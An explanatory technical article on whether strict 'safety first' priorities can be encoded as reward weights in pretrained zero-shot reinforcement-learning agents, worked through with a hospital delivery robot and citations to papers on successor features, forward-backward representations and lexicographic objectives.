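# Why strict priorities cannot be written as reward weights in pretrained agents

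## Pretrained agents, reward weights and strict priorities

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number that a designer assigns to what happens. Usually the designer fixes the reward before training, so a new task requires new training. Over the past decade, researchers have also built agents that first explore their surroundings without a task. A user later states the task as a list of numbers, called the weight vector, and the agent works out at once how to behave. The weights act as exchange rates that set, for example, how many delivered parcels make up for one broken vase. But people often want to tell a machine to avoid hurting anyone first, and only then to do its job. It isn't obvious that a list of exchange rates can express this priority.

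### A delivery robot

One example of an agent is a robot that carries parcels around a hospital and can bump into people. Its state is everything that affects what happens next: where it is, what it carries and where people are standing. An action is something it can do in that state, such as moving one square to the left. A policy is a rule that picks an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The reward is a number the robot receives at each step. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards, so a reward k steps further off counts γ^k times as much. The states, actions, rewards, discount factor and probabilities of moving from one state to another make up a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) defines it in much the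 same terms.

The value function Q(s,a) of a policy is the expected discounted sum of rewards if the robot takes action a in state s and follows the policy from then on. Suppose a delivery gives a reward of 1, a collision gives a reward of −1, and γ is 0.9. A collision doesn't stop the delivery, and the run ends once the parcel arrives. The robot can cross the lobby, with a 10% chance of a collision on the first step and a delivery on the second, or take a back corridor where nobody walks and deliver on the fourth. The lobby has value −0.1 + 0.9 = 0.8 and the corridor has value 0.9³ = 0.729, so a robot that maximises value crosses the lobby.

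### Training before there is a task

In reward-free pretraining, the robot learns how the building works, and many ways of acting in it, before anyone tells it what to do there. Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2023), in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, define zero-shot reinforcement learning by what the agent must do after this pretraining, in which it sees only transitions (a state, an action, the next state). When given a reward function, it must immediately return a good policy by elementary computation, with no more learning or planning.

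In principle this is easy, as they point out, because one could list every possible reward up to some precision and learn the best policy for each. That list is far too long in practice, so real methods have to exploit what different tasks share. Touati and his co-authors tried eleven methods on 13 simulated tasks, including reaching points in a maze and making a four-legged body walk or jump. The best one, the forward-backward method described below, averaged 81% of the score of a conventional agent trained on the same data plus the task's rewards. The environments were small and deterministic, so the figure is more a proof of concept than a forecast of how well hospital robots would do.

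### Successor features

The older route starts from features, numbers that the agent computes from each step. Give the robot two of them. The safety feature is −1 when it hits someone and 0 otherwise; the delivery feature is 1 when a parcel arrives and 0 otherwise. (Features that a network learns for itself are rarely this readable.) Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward at each step is a weighted sum of the features, r = φ · w, where φ is the list of features and w the weight vector. The rest is substitution:

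Q(s,a) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

= E[φ₁·w + γφ₂·w + γ²φ₃·w + …]

= E[φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …] · w

= ψ(s,a) · w

The first line defines the value function, where E is the expected value when the robot takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. The second line replaces each reward with φ · w. The third moves w outside the brackets, which is valid because w is the same at every step. The expected discounted sums of the features remain inside, and they form the vector of successor features, ψ. This vector depends on the building and the policy but not on the task.

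In the example, crossing the lobby has ψ = (−0.1, 0.9) and the back corridor has ψ = (0, 0.729). With w = (1, 1), the values are 0.8 and 0.729, as before. If a user who cares more about collisions sets w = (10, 1), the lobby's value drops to −0.1, the corridor's stays at 0.729, and the robot takes the corridor without retraining. Barreto and his co-authors compare w to taste, because water and food stay the same while how much an animal wants each depends on whether it is thirsty or hungry.

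All this evaluates a given policy, but the robot still has to find a good one. The original method keeps a library of policies and, in each state, takes the action with the highest value under any of them. Barreto and colleagues prove that, with exact values, the resulting policy is at least as good as every policy in the library. A later version, universal successor features, replaces the library by labeling each policy with the weight vector w for which it is best. The agent learns ψ(s,a,w) and picks the action with the largest ψ(s,a,w) · w. If training succeeds, this policy is optimal for any reward that is a weighted sum of the features. The guarantee does not extend to other rewards, and if no feature registers collisions, w cannot be used to instruct the robot about them.

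### Forward-backward representations

Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, removed the need to choose features beforehand. Assume for now that there are finitely many states and actions. Each policy then has a table M, which does not include the reward. Its entry for two state-action pairs is the expected discounted number of times the robot will be at the second pair if it starts from the first. Multiplying these entries by the reward r at each second pair and summing gives the value function, Q = Mr.

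There is one such table for every policy, which is far too much to store. So Touati and Ollivier label policies by a vector z of d numbers and look for two smaller objects, F and B, whose product gives the table for each of those policies: M = FᵀB, where F may depend on z and B may not. Now let a reward R arrive. The derivation is short:

Q = FᵀBR, and with z = BR this becomes Q(s,a) = F(s,a,z) · z

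Here BR is the sum, over all pairs, of each pair's B vector times its reward (in practice the agent averages over recorded data). Training also makes the policy labeled z always take the action with the largest F(s,a,z) · z. For z = BR, that quantity is the policy's own value function. So the policy always takes the best action according to its own value function, which makes it optimal.

Given a state, an action and a policy, F summarises where the robot will go. B summarises the ways to reach a place. If the product of F at one state-action pair and B at another is large, a robot following that policy can be expected to spend time at the second pair after leaving the first. The two routes are closely related, since Touati and colleagues show that F is itself a set of successor features, for basic features built from B, with z corresponding to w. A safety weight therefore means the same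 in both. If one reward describes safety and another describes the task, the combined reward of λ times the first plus the second has a z equal to λ times the safety vector plus the task vector. The optimal value functions do not add up in this way, because F changes with z.

The title's "all rewards" holds exactly only if d is large enough. Touati and Ollivier proved that exact F and B then exist in a finite environment. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, proved that d must be at least the number of state-action pairs. A robot with a thousand possible states and four actions would need 4,000 numbers in z, and one with continuous positions would need infinitely many. With a smaller d, there are always some rewards for which the error in the predicted optimal value is arbitrarily large. A modest d can still work well in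 practice, and Touati and Ollivier used about 100 for navigation in the video game Ms. Pacman from screen images. But a real agent of this kind is exactly right for at most a d-dimensional family of rewards, just as with successor features.

The name "reward-free" is also slightly imprecise. In *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025) class both forward-backward agents and universal successor features as "pseudo reward-free", because the agent trains on random rewards that carry no information about the later task. Each of these rewards is a single number per step, so the agent practises finding the best policy for one scalar reward at a time and never practises obeying two rewards in order of importance.

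The simplest task to express this way is reaching a goal. The reward is 1 at one state-action pair g and 0 everywhere else. Only one term of BR is then nonzero, so z = B(g), up to a positive factor that doesn't affect which policy is best, and the value of an action is the expected discounted time the robot will spend at g. With successor features, the obvious equivalent is one feature per state and a w that is 1 for the goal state and 0 for the others. Far fewer features can be enough, and Touati and colleagues note that a sine and a cosine suffice to reach any position on a ring of n positions. An agent that accepts only goals is limited to this special case. A forward-backward agent can also accept forbidden state-action pairs, for which Touati and Ollivier set z to B at the goal minus λ times the sum of B over the forbidden pairs, where λ is a weight that someone has to choose.

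### Three ways to put safety first

A person who says that safety comes first may well mean that no value of λ is right, because no number of parcels makes up for an injury, but they may also mean something weaker. Three conflicting rules are in common use.

Suppose the robot has three policies for its working day, called Careful, Steady and Express. From the start of the day, Careful has expected discounted totals of 0.02 collisions and 6 deliveries. Steady has 0.10 collisions and 7 deliveries, and Express has 0.12 collisions and 10 deliveries.

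A strict priority, or lexicographic order, ranks two policies by the first objective on which they differ, as a dictionary orders words by the first letter on which they differ. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) defines this order for vectors, comparing them entry by entry, and illustrates it with an agent on a small map. The agent gives up a high reward on one side because the other side is safer, but goes for the reward when it starts from a point where both sides are equally safe. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) formally defines the best policy under this rule as one that maximises the first reward and, among all the policies that do so, also maximises the second.

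A thresholded priority makes the first objective count only up to a set level. If the level is 0.10 collisions, Careful and Steady both meet it, so they tie on safety and are ranked by deliveries. Express has more collisions than the level allows and ranks below both. A harm limit, which the literature calls a constrained Markov decision process, caps expected harm and maximises task performance among the policies that stay within the cap. It does not rank the policies that exceed the cap.

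| Rule | Result for the three policies |
|---|---|
| Strict priority | Careful, then Steady, then Express |
| Thresholded priority at 0.10 | Steady, then Careful, then Express |
| Harm limit of 0.10 | Steady, then Careful; Express not allowed |
| Thresholded priority at 0.01 | Careful, then Steady, then Express |
| Harm limit of 0.01 | None of the three allowed |

The last two rows show how thresholds differ from limits. At 0.10, both select the same policy. No policy can meet 0.01, so the threshold ranks policies by safety, while the limit rules out every policy. Skalse and colleagues see it as an advantage of strict priorities that the user needn't know in advance how safe the environment allows the agent to be. The drawback, shown in the first row, is that the robot gives up deliveries for any reduction in risk, and deliveries matter only in exact ties. Estimated values are almost never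 exactly equal, so Skalse and colleagues' algorithms allow a small tolerance, measured from the best attainable value rather than from a fixed level.

Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, report that the few earlier methods for problems with thresholds were heuristics without guarantees, because the Bellman equation doesn't apply to these problems. That equation expresses the value of a state in terms of the next reward and the value of the next state. Nearly everything in reinforcement learning uses it, including the training of ψ, F and B.

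### Ranking every policy, or only finding the best

A weight vector could replace these rules in two senses. Some w might rank all policies in the same order as the rule, or some w might only rank the right policy first in one particular environment. It's easy to rule out the first and wrongly conclude that the second is ruled out too.

If deliveries have a weight of 1 and safety has a weight of λ, a policy's score is its deliveries minus λ times its collisions. At λ = 100, Careful scores 4, Express −2 and Steady −3. Careful comes first, as it should under strict priority, but Express and Steady are in the wrong order. At λ = 200, Careful scores 2, Steady −13 and Express −14, so a large enough weight reproduces the full strict-priority order for these three policies. This doesn't hold for every set of policies. Shakerinava and colleagues treat it as well known that no single number can reproduce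 a strict priority in general, and the next section explains why using the same kind of robot.

The thresholded rule at 0.10 does worse even on the easier question. It ranks Steady first, but Steady beats Careful only if λ is below 12.5 and beats Express only if λ is above 150. No safety weight therefore puts Steady first, as long as deliveries are rewarded.

Research on what rewards can express distinguishes between specifying which policies are acceptable and specifying how policies rank. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel et al., 2021) lets a person state a task as a set of acceptable policies or as a partial ordering of policies, among other forms. Some ways of stating goals can express one but not the other. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the example of linear temporal logic, a language for conditions such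 as "the robot eventually reaches the ward". When neither the environment nor the policy involves chance, each policy either satisfies such a condition or doesn't, so the condition can separate good policies from bad ones but can't rank three policies from best to worst.

A reward that depends only on the current step sometimes cannot separate acceptable policies from unacceptable ones. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) describes two policies that differ only in a state that neither ever reaches, so no such reward can give one a higher value than the other from the start. A multidimensional reward, which combines several rewards side by side, can separate more sets of policies. In *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, Miura (2023) proved that, except in degenerate cases, for every set of deterministic policies some multidimensional reward picks out exactly that set.

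For a pretrained agent, it is often enough in practice that the weights select the right policy, since the user receives only that policy and never sees how the agent would have ranked the others. But weights that select the right policy in one situation can select the wrong one in another. Suppose the robot starts at a second depot, where only the Steady and Express routes are open, with the same totals as before. At λ = 100 it takes Express, the more dangerous of the two, although the same weights made it behave as strict priority requires at the first depot.

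## A delivery robot: when a large safety weight works and when it fails

At the second depot, the user could correct the robot by raising the safety weight above 150. Whether any weight is large enough that nobody would ever have to raise it again depends on how small the differences in harm between the robot's options can be.

### Why no weight is always large enough

Write M for the safety weight λ, and harm for expected discounted collisions. Take two policies, one of which is safer by Δh while the other makes Δd more deliveries. The safer policy has the higher score when

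M · Δh > Δd, or M > Δd / Δh

Strict priority ranks the safer policy first whenever Δh is above zero, however small Δh is and however large Δd is. So M has to exceed Δd/Δh for every such pair of policies. Suppose M is 1,000,000, and one policy makes one more delivery than another but causes 1/2,000,000 more harm. The safer policy comes first only if M is above 2,000,000, so this M ranks the less safe policy first. Any other finite M fails in the same way, because Δh can always be smaller.

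Even a robot with a handful of routes has such pairs if it can act at random. Under a policy called Half-load, the robot drives the same rounds as under Careful but leaves half the parcels behind, so it has the same 0.02 collisions but 3 deliveries instead of 6. Under a mixed policy, the robot chooses at random each morning, following Express (0.12 collisions, 10 deliveries) with probability p and Careful otherwise. This mixture has 0.02 + 0.1p collisions and 6 + 4p deliveries. Strict priority ranks Half-load above it for every p above zero, because Half-load has fewer collisions. The weighted scores give the same ranking only if 0.1p · M > 3 + 4p, which means M > 30/p + 40. This bound is 3,040 at p = 0.01 and 300,040 at p = 0.0001, and it grows without limit as p approaches zero, so no single M works for every p.

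*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves this in general. Suppose a rule ranks policies by their expected discounted totals for several rewards. If a single reward that depends only on the current state and action gives the same ranking, then some weighted sum of the original rewards does too. No weighted sum gives the ranking that strict priority does, so no such reward can reproduce it. The exceptions are degenerate cases, such as when the two rewards already rank all policies in the same order.

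Replacing the weighted sum with a more complicated formula doesn't help either. Razzaq, Theurkauf and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality*, study robots that plan paths under physical limits on their movement. They prove that when costs can take any non-negative value, no function that turns a list of costs into one number can represent a strict priority.

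We can see why by counting. At a fixed level of harm, outcomes with 0 to 10 deliveries would take up a stretch of the number line, with 0 deliveries at the bottom and 10 at the top. Each level of harm needs its own stretch, and no two can overlap, because every outcome at a lower level of harm must score above every outcome at a higher one. Every stretch contains at least one fraction, so each level of harm would need a different fraction. But there are more possible levels of harm than fractions, because all the fractions can be arranged in a single list and the levels of harm can't.

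A large enough weight works for comparing individual days, because the robot's daily counts of collisions and deliveries are whole numbers. If it never makes more than 99 deliveries in a day, a weight of 100 per collision ranks any two days by collisions first and deliveries second. Razzaq and colleagues give the general method for any number of costs. This guarantee doesn't extend to choosing between policies, because the robot has to compare their expected totals, which can be fractions.

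If deliveries have a weight of zero, only safety counts. The score is then minus the harm, so Half-load ties with Careful, and a robot that stays in its charging bay and hits nobody ties with every harmless way of delivering parcels. Under strict priority, deliveries would break these ties, but with a weight of zero they can't. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best, so weights of M for safety and 1 for deliveries are equivalent to 1 for safety and 1/M for deliveries, which approaches zero as M grows. Strict priority would need a delivery weight that is positive but smaller than every other positive number, and no such real number exists.

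### Preferences that no single number can represent

Shakerinava and colleagues reach the same obstacle from the other direction. They start from what a person prefers and work out what kind of reward could represent it. The preferences are over lotteries, where a lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. In 1947, von Neumann and Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, showed that a single number per outcome is enough if the preferences satisfy four axioms. The person then always prefers the lottery with the higher expected number. The axioms are:

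- Completeness: the person can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: someone who likes p at least as much as q, and q at least as much as r, likes p at least as much as r.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which of them is better.
- Continuity: if p is at least as good as q, and q is at least as good as r, then some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q.

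Shakerinava and colleagues add to these an axiom called Safety First. Under this axiom, one outcome is so bad that any lottery with a chance of it, however small, is worse than every lottery without it.

Suppose that for the hospital robot this outcome is a patient's death. Ten deliveries are better than one, and one is better than a death. Continuity then requires some probability of death at which a gamble between ten deliveries and a death is exactly as good as one certain delivery. Under Safety First, the gamble is better when that probability is zero and worse when it is any higher. The two options are never equally good, so Safety First contradicts continuity.

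Suppose someone uses a single number anyway. Let ten deliveries be worth 10, one delivery 1 and a death −L. The robot prefers gambling on ten deliveries to making one safely whenever the probability of death is below 9/(10 + L). If L is a million, it accepts a risk of almost nine in a million to deliver nine more parcels. A larger L reduces the risk the robot will accept, but no finite L reduces it to zero.

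In 1954 Melvin Hausner showed that if one drops continuity and keeps the other three axioms, each outcome gets a list of numbers instead of one number, and the person compares the expected lists in dictionary order. His theorem doesn't specify how long the list must be, but Shakerinava and colleagues show that two entries are enough if a single catastrophic outcome is the only reason continuity fails. A safe outcome gets (0, u), where u is its ordinary utility, and the catastrophe gets (−1, 0). The expected first entry is then minus the probability of catastrophe, so the person prefers the lottery with the lower probability of catastrophe and considers ordinary utility only if the two probabilities are equal.

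Extending the argument from single outcomes to a robot that acts step by step assumes that past events don't affect preferences about the future. This gives a rule for adding up rewards in which a catastrophe ends the run, and each reward is multiplied by the probability that the rest of the run is safe. If a delivery worth 1 is followed by a 10% chance of catastrophe, the delivery adds 0.9. With a weighted reward, by contrast, a later collision doesn't reduce what the delivery robot gets for parcels it has already delivered.

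Shakerinava and colleagues prove that, in a finite environment, an agent with strict priorities has a single deterministic policy that is best from every starting state. As in ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent takes the action with the highest optimal value in each state, but here the value is a list, and the agent compares lists in dictionary order. The proof assumes that the agent discounts every entry of the list, so it covers the delivery robot, which discounts both collisions and deliveries. It doesn't directly cover their model of a single catastrophe, where the probability of catastrophe is undiscounted. They contrast strict priorities with harm limits, under which the best policy may have to randomise and may depend on where the robot starts. They attribute the difference to harm limits violating independence as well as continuity.

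So the policy that a strict priority calls for exists and is ordinary, at least in a finite environment with discounting. The remaining question is whether reward weights can lead an agent to it. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that a single reward may be enough for a particular task when the environment is known and fixed.

### The case for a large weight

The strongest reply to the impossibility proof is that the user needs only the best policy, not a full ranking of policies. Skalse and Abate agree that for any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, there is a single reward that makes it optimal. For example, the reward could be 1 when the robot takes the action that policy would take and 0 otherwise. But you would have to know the policy already to write this reward. The more useful claim is that the right policy also maximizes the ordinary score, deliveries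 minus M times harm, once M is large enough.

This is true for geometric reasons when the environment has finitely many states and actions. Harm and deliveries are both weighted sums of a policy's expected discounted visits to each state-action pair. The visit counts that policies can produce form a polytope, a solid with flat sides and finitely many corners, and each corner corresponds to a deterministic policy.

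Each policy can be plotted as a point, with harm increasing to the right and deliveries increasing upward. Together, the points fill a polygon. Under strict priority, the best policy is the leftmost point or, if several are equally far left, the highest of them. From there, the upper boundary climbs to the right in straight edges, each flatter than the one before. The slope of the first edge is the number of deliveries the robot gains per unit of extra harm. This slope is finite because the edge joins two corners with different amounts of harm. If M is larger than this slope, moving right along the boundary lowers the score, so the best policy under strict priority also has the highest score.

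For the earlier policies, the first edge runs from Careful to Express and has a slope of 4/0.1 = 40, so any M above 40 selects Careful. Half-load made the full ranking impossible, but it doesn't affect which policy is selected. It lies directly below Careful on the plot, so it never has the best score.

Operations researchers have long studied when weights can replace a strict order, in papers such as *Equivalent weights for lexicographic multi-objective programs* (1982) and *Preemptive and nonpreemptive multi-objective programming* (1983). Friedlander (2005), in *Exact regularization of linear programs*, proved that a large enough weight on the first objective always works when the objectives are linear and the set of options has flat sides. Friedlander and Tseng (2006), in *Exact Regularization of Convex Programs*, found the exact condition for a much wider class of problems. For the robot,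 a finite M works if and only if the problem of maximising deliveries while keeping harm at its minimum has a Lagrange multiplier. This is a finite number λ such that the robot gains at most λ deliveries for each unit of harm above the minimum. Any M above λ gives the same answer as the strict priority.

In a fixed building, a single safety weight can work for every task whose rewards stay within known bounds. Suppose that every task reward lies between 0 and 1 and that γ is 0.9, so no policy can have a task value above 10. Let Δ be the smallest nonzero amount, from any starting state, by which a deterministic policy's harm can exceed the minimum. If M is above 10/Δ, the penalty for any such excess is greater than 10, which no task reward can offset. This helps with a pretrained agent, whose user may set a new task every hour. But Δ is hard to find. A building with only 20 states and four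 actions in each has about a trillion deterministic policies, and the differences in harm between them can be very small.

### How large the weight has to be

Suppose the robot can take route A, with no harm and 10 deliveries, or route B, with harm of 0.01 and 60 deliveries. With a safety weight of M, route A scores 10 and route B scores 60 − 0.01M, so A scores higher only if M exceeds 5,000. If B's harm is 0.0001, M must exceed 500,000.

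| Harm on route B | Deliveries on route B | Route A wins if M is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 60 | 5,000 |
| 0.0001 | 60 | 500,000 |
| 0.0001 | 110 | 1,000,000 |

The harm figures depend on how the building works and the delivery figures depend on the task, so a user has to know something about both before choosing M. Oddly, the safer route B becomes, the larger M must be to keep the robot on route A. If the user sets M to 10,000 and the harm on route B is 0.01, B scores −40 and the robot takes A. If someone then puts up a mirror at a blind corner, which cuts the harm on B to 0.0001, B scores 59 and the robot switches to it. Many people would be happy with that switch, which means they don't want safety to come strictly first.

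Discounting can make the differences far smaller. Suppose that collecting one more parcel now makes it certain that the robot will hit someone 200 steps later. With γ = 0.9, the parcel adds 1 to the score, while the collision adds only 0.9²⁰⁰, or about 0.0000000007, to the harm. The robot leaves the parcel alone only if M exceeds about 1.4 billion. A sufficient weight exists because the environment is finite, but a designer would be unlikely to guess it.

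People who solve one known problem at a time can calculate the weight. *A column-generation approach for an electricity technician routing and scheduling problem* (2026) describes a scheduling problem in which completing as much repair work as possible comes strictly before saving on travel. Its method computes the weight M from each problem and keeps it as small as possible while still enforcing the order. *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems* (2025) notes that the weights in a line of earlier results depend on the numbers in the problem's constraints. This dependence is a practical nuisance for robots and vehicles that constantly meet new situations. According to *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026), weights are the most common way to set priorities in motion planning, but they depend heavily on the scenario and are easy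 to misinterpret.

Some designers settle for protecting only large differences in the main reward. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) trains search agents on the quality of their answers, scored from 0 to 1, plus a bonus of at most 0.25 for finding useful material along the way. The bonus is too small to lift a worthless answer above a perfect one. But an answer that scores 0.6 and earns the full bonus totals 0.85, which outranks an answer that scores 0.8 and earns no bonus. The researchers tried several bonus sizes on saved runs to see how often such reversals happened.

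Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, looked for a formula for the smallest sufficient penalty. In their setting there is no discounting, and every run ends in either a goal state or an unsafe state. A policy counts as safe if, from every state, it makes the probability of an unsafe ending as low as possible. They prove that optimal policies are safe if the reward for entering an unsafe state is below both the lowest ordinary reward and

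(R_min − R_max) · D / C

R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest rewards for a step. D, the diameter, is the longest expected run, in steps, under any policy that is sure to finish. C, the controllability, measures how much the choice of policy affects the probability of a safe ending. The paper gives C as 1 when nothing is left to chance, and C falls towards 0 as chance has more influence on the outcome. With step rewards between −1 and 0 and a D of 20, the penalty has to exceed 20 if C is 1, and 20,000 if C is 0.001.

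The formula is nearly equivalent to Δd/Δh. The range of rewards times the length of a run limits the reward at stake, and C corresponds to the difference in harm. Nangue Tasse and colleagues illustrate the formula with a walk along four states where each step gives a reward of −1 and the unsafe state is nearer than the goal. If moves never go wrong and the penalty is 1, the optimal policy is to walk straight into the unsafe state, because the run ends there after fewer steps. With a penalty above 2, the agent goes to the goal. As moves become less reliable, C approaches 0 and the required penalty grows without bound.

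The formula is better as a safe upper estimate than as an exact minimum. According to the theorem, no smaller penalty works, but in part of the four-state experiment a smaller penalty based on C alone was enough. Under Nangue Tasse and colleagues' definition of C, any two different policies that are equally safe would make it 0, so the definition only makes sense if such pairs are excluded. They also found that penalties larger than necessary slow learning. Their practical algorithm estimates the penalty while the agent learns the task, but a pretrained agent that must act at once doesn't have that opportunity.

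Penalties are easier to set when the agent can avoid failure altogether. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) proves that, under certain conditions, any large enough penalty for failure produces policies that are optimal among the safe ones. Under these conditions, every action that leads out of the safe region is immediately worse, so the agent never has a reason to leave.

### A robot that can choose its speed

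The case for a large weight relied on the first edge of the polygon having a finite slope. If the robot can choose any speed, there may be no first edge. Suppose that at a crawl the robot can't hurt anyone, and let v, between 0 and 1, be how far it goes above a crawl. It makes 10v extra deliveries. Its expected harm h is v², which is plausible if injuries depend on the energy of an impact, since energy grows with the square of speed. The extra deliveries are then 10 times the square root of h, and the robot chooses h to maximise

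10√h − Mh

The derivative is 5/√h − M. Setting it to zero gives √h = 5/M, and therefore

h = 25/M²

The robot accepts some harm at every M. At M = 5,000 it accepts harm of one in a million, and at M = 500,000 one in ten billion. Strict priority requires exactly zero, so the robot should stay at a crawl. No weight achieves this, because the deliveries gained per unit of harm are 10/√h, which grows without limit as h approaches zero. On the plot, the boundary leaves the safest point vertically and then bends to the right, so no finite weight satisfies Friedlander and Tseng's condition.

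Friedlander and Tseng give a similar counterexample with three variables and a curved set of options. In the robot's terms, the best choice for a weight of M has harm of 1/(4(1 + M)²). As M grows, this choice approaches the strict-priority answer but never equals it. They show that replacing the second objective with a perfectly smooth function doesn't fix this.

Limiting the robot to a fixed list of speeds fixes the problem if M is large enough. If the slowest setting above a crawl is v = 0.1, it adds 1 delivery and 0.01 harm, so any M above 100 keeps the robot at a crawl. If that setting is v = 0.001, M has to exceed 10,000. The required M keeps growing as the settings get finer, and no finite M is large enough if the robot can vary its speed continuously.

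A large safety weight can keep a robot's harm close to the minimum. If no policy makes more than G deliveries beyond those of the safest one, the policy with the best score under a weight of M exceeds the minimum harm by at most G/M, because the penalty for any greater excess would outweigh the reward for the extra deliveries. With G = 10 and M = 5,000, the limit is 0.002, and the robot that chooses its speed stays far below it. People can therefore calculate a weight if they know how much excess harm they would tolerate and roughly how much the task can be worth. This assumes that the agent finds the policy with the best score, which gets harder as M grows because M multiplies small errors in the agent's estimate of harm.

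A planner can use a tolerance for near-ties instead of weights. Razzaq and colleagues' planner keeps every path whose first cost is within a set tolerance of the lowest found, then picks the one with the lowest second cost. With two costs, the error shrinks as the tolerance shrinks.

With three priorities, the method can go badly wrong. Suppose they are harm, then delay, then battery use, with tolerances of 0.01 for harm and one minute for delay. One path has no harm, a delay of 10 minutes and uses 1 unit of battery. Another has harm of 0.005, a delay of 2 minutes and uses 100 units. Both are within the tolerance for harm, but the first path's delay is more than one minute longer, so the planner chooses the second, even though it does more harm and uses 100 times as much battery. Razzaq and colleagues prove that there is no limit to how bad the result on the third priority can get.

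### The dispute over scalar reward

In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton proposed that intelligence and all its abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward, by which they meant a single number per step. They acknowledged that agents may have several objectives, but pointed out that a single number can represent weighted combinations of them. In their view, methods designed for several objectives solve special cases, which a solution to the general problem of maximising reward would also cover.

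*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) replies that this gets the relation backwards. A single reward is a list of rewards with one entry, so a method for lists also handles single rewards, but not the reverse. The paper gives two examples of what weighted sums can't do. They can't express a strict priority, which has no representation as a single number, and they can't select a policy that lies in a dent of the boundary, below the straight line between two of its neighbours. Steady is such a policy, which is why no safety weight selected it when the threshold was 0.10. Dents matter for thresholds and harm limits, but not for strict priorities, whose best policy is always at the end of the boundary.

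Vamplew and colleagues argue that even if evolution selects for reproduction alone, the animals it produces have separate drives for food, water and company, and how much of one they will trade for another depends on the situation. Silver and his co-authors hold that an agent with a single reward could develop such drives internally. Vamplew and colleagues accept that this is conceivable, but say the agent would have to modify its own internal structure. They think it more practical to design the agent with several objectives from the start.

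They also argue from safety. *Reward is enough* describes an agent that is rewarded for each round pebble it collects and might learn to use tools, persuade people and found a company to collect more. Vamplew and colleagues find this uncomfortably close to a well-known thought experiment in which a very capable machine enslaves humanity to make paperclips. An agent that keeps its objectives separate can at least report which objective it sacrificed for another. It can also hand a decision back to people when it faces an unfamiliar trade-off.

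Both sides are partly right about strict priorities. Vamplew and colleagues are right that no single number represents the ordering. But Silver and colleagues are interested in what an agent learns to do in one environment, and in a finite environment, a weighted sum with a large enough weight M leads to the policy that the strict priority calls for. The disagreement matters more when someone must write the reward before knowing the building or the task.

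Vamplew and colleagues want agents to learn about each objective separately, regardless of its current priority, so that they can adapt at once when priorities change. A pretrained successor-feature agent does this, but it still chooses actions by a weighted sum, so its user still has to find a large enough M.

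## A forward-backward agent given a safety-first reward

Suppose the hospital robot's user sets a safety weight of 5,000, roughly the weight needed to keep the robot off route B when that route had harm of 0.01 and allowed 50 more deliveries than route A. A forward-backward agent receives this weight only through a vector z, which is computed from the rewards of a sample of states. It then uses z to choose actions through networks that are only approximately right. The safety priority can be lost at several points in this process.

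### From labelled states to a policy

To give an agent a task, Touati and colleagues drew 10,000 states from the training data and labeled each with its reward. They multiplied each reward by that state's B vector, averaged the products to get z, and rescaled z to a length of √d, where d is the number of entries in z. In each state, the agent then took the action with the largest F(s,a,z) · z. When actions were continuous, as with motor torques, the agent couldn't compare them all, so another network learned to output an action close to the best one.

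Rescaling doesn't change which policy is best, but it leaves very little room for the task when the safety weight is large. Take an agent with d = 2, far too small for real use, and some illustrative numbers. Of the 10,000 sampled states, 10 show a collision and have a reward of −5,000, and 100 show a delivery in the east wing and have a reward of 1. All other rewards are 0. B is (1, −1) for the collisions and (1, 1) for the deliveries. Then

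z = [10 · (−5,000) · (1, −1) + 100 · 1 · (1, 1)] / 10,000 = (−4.99, 5.01)

Rescaled to a length of √2, this is (−0.998, 1.002). If the parcels go to the west wing instead, where B is (−1, −1), the rescaled vector is (−1.002, 0.998). Without the safety term, the two tasks would have opposite vectors, (1, 1) and (−1, −1). With it, the vectors differ by only 0.004 in each entry, and the networks have to distinguish east from west by that difference. Exact networks could do this, but the training did not focus on such fine distinctions. Half of the training vectors pointed in random directions, and the other half were B vectors of random states.

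### What the 2023 tests measured

Touati and colleagues reported the 81% average for forward-backward agents after training each method on fixed datasets collected by three exploration programs. They ran nearly every combination of method, task and dataset with 10 random seeds, and set d to 50, or to 100 in the maze. On the data from one of these programs, RND, forward-backward agents reached 85% of the conventional agent's score. The runner-up, a successor-feature agent whose features change gradually between neighbouring states, reached 74% overall.

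The individual scores behind these averages vary widely. On a scale that runs to about 1,000, the forward-backward agent scored around 650 for making the four-legged body jump when it learned from two of the datasets, but 183 with the third. The conventional agent also did poorly with that dataset.

The tasks also suited the method. A body that has to walk or run earns some reward for its speed or posture in a large share of states, so 10,000 labels describe the task well. In the maze, where only reaching the goal earns reward, the researchers skipped the sample and set z directly from the known goal. All the tasks were of the kind "stand", "run" or "reach this point", and none required the agent to avoid a rare, dangerous state while doing something else.

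Two years later, Ollivier (2025), in *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, still called successor features and forward-backward representations the most successful approaches to zero-shot reinforcement learning. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, write more cautiously that forward-backward agents can approximate the best policy for any single-number reward under some constraints on d.

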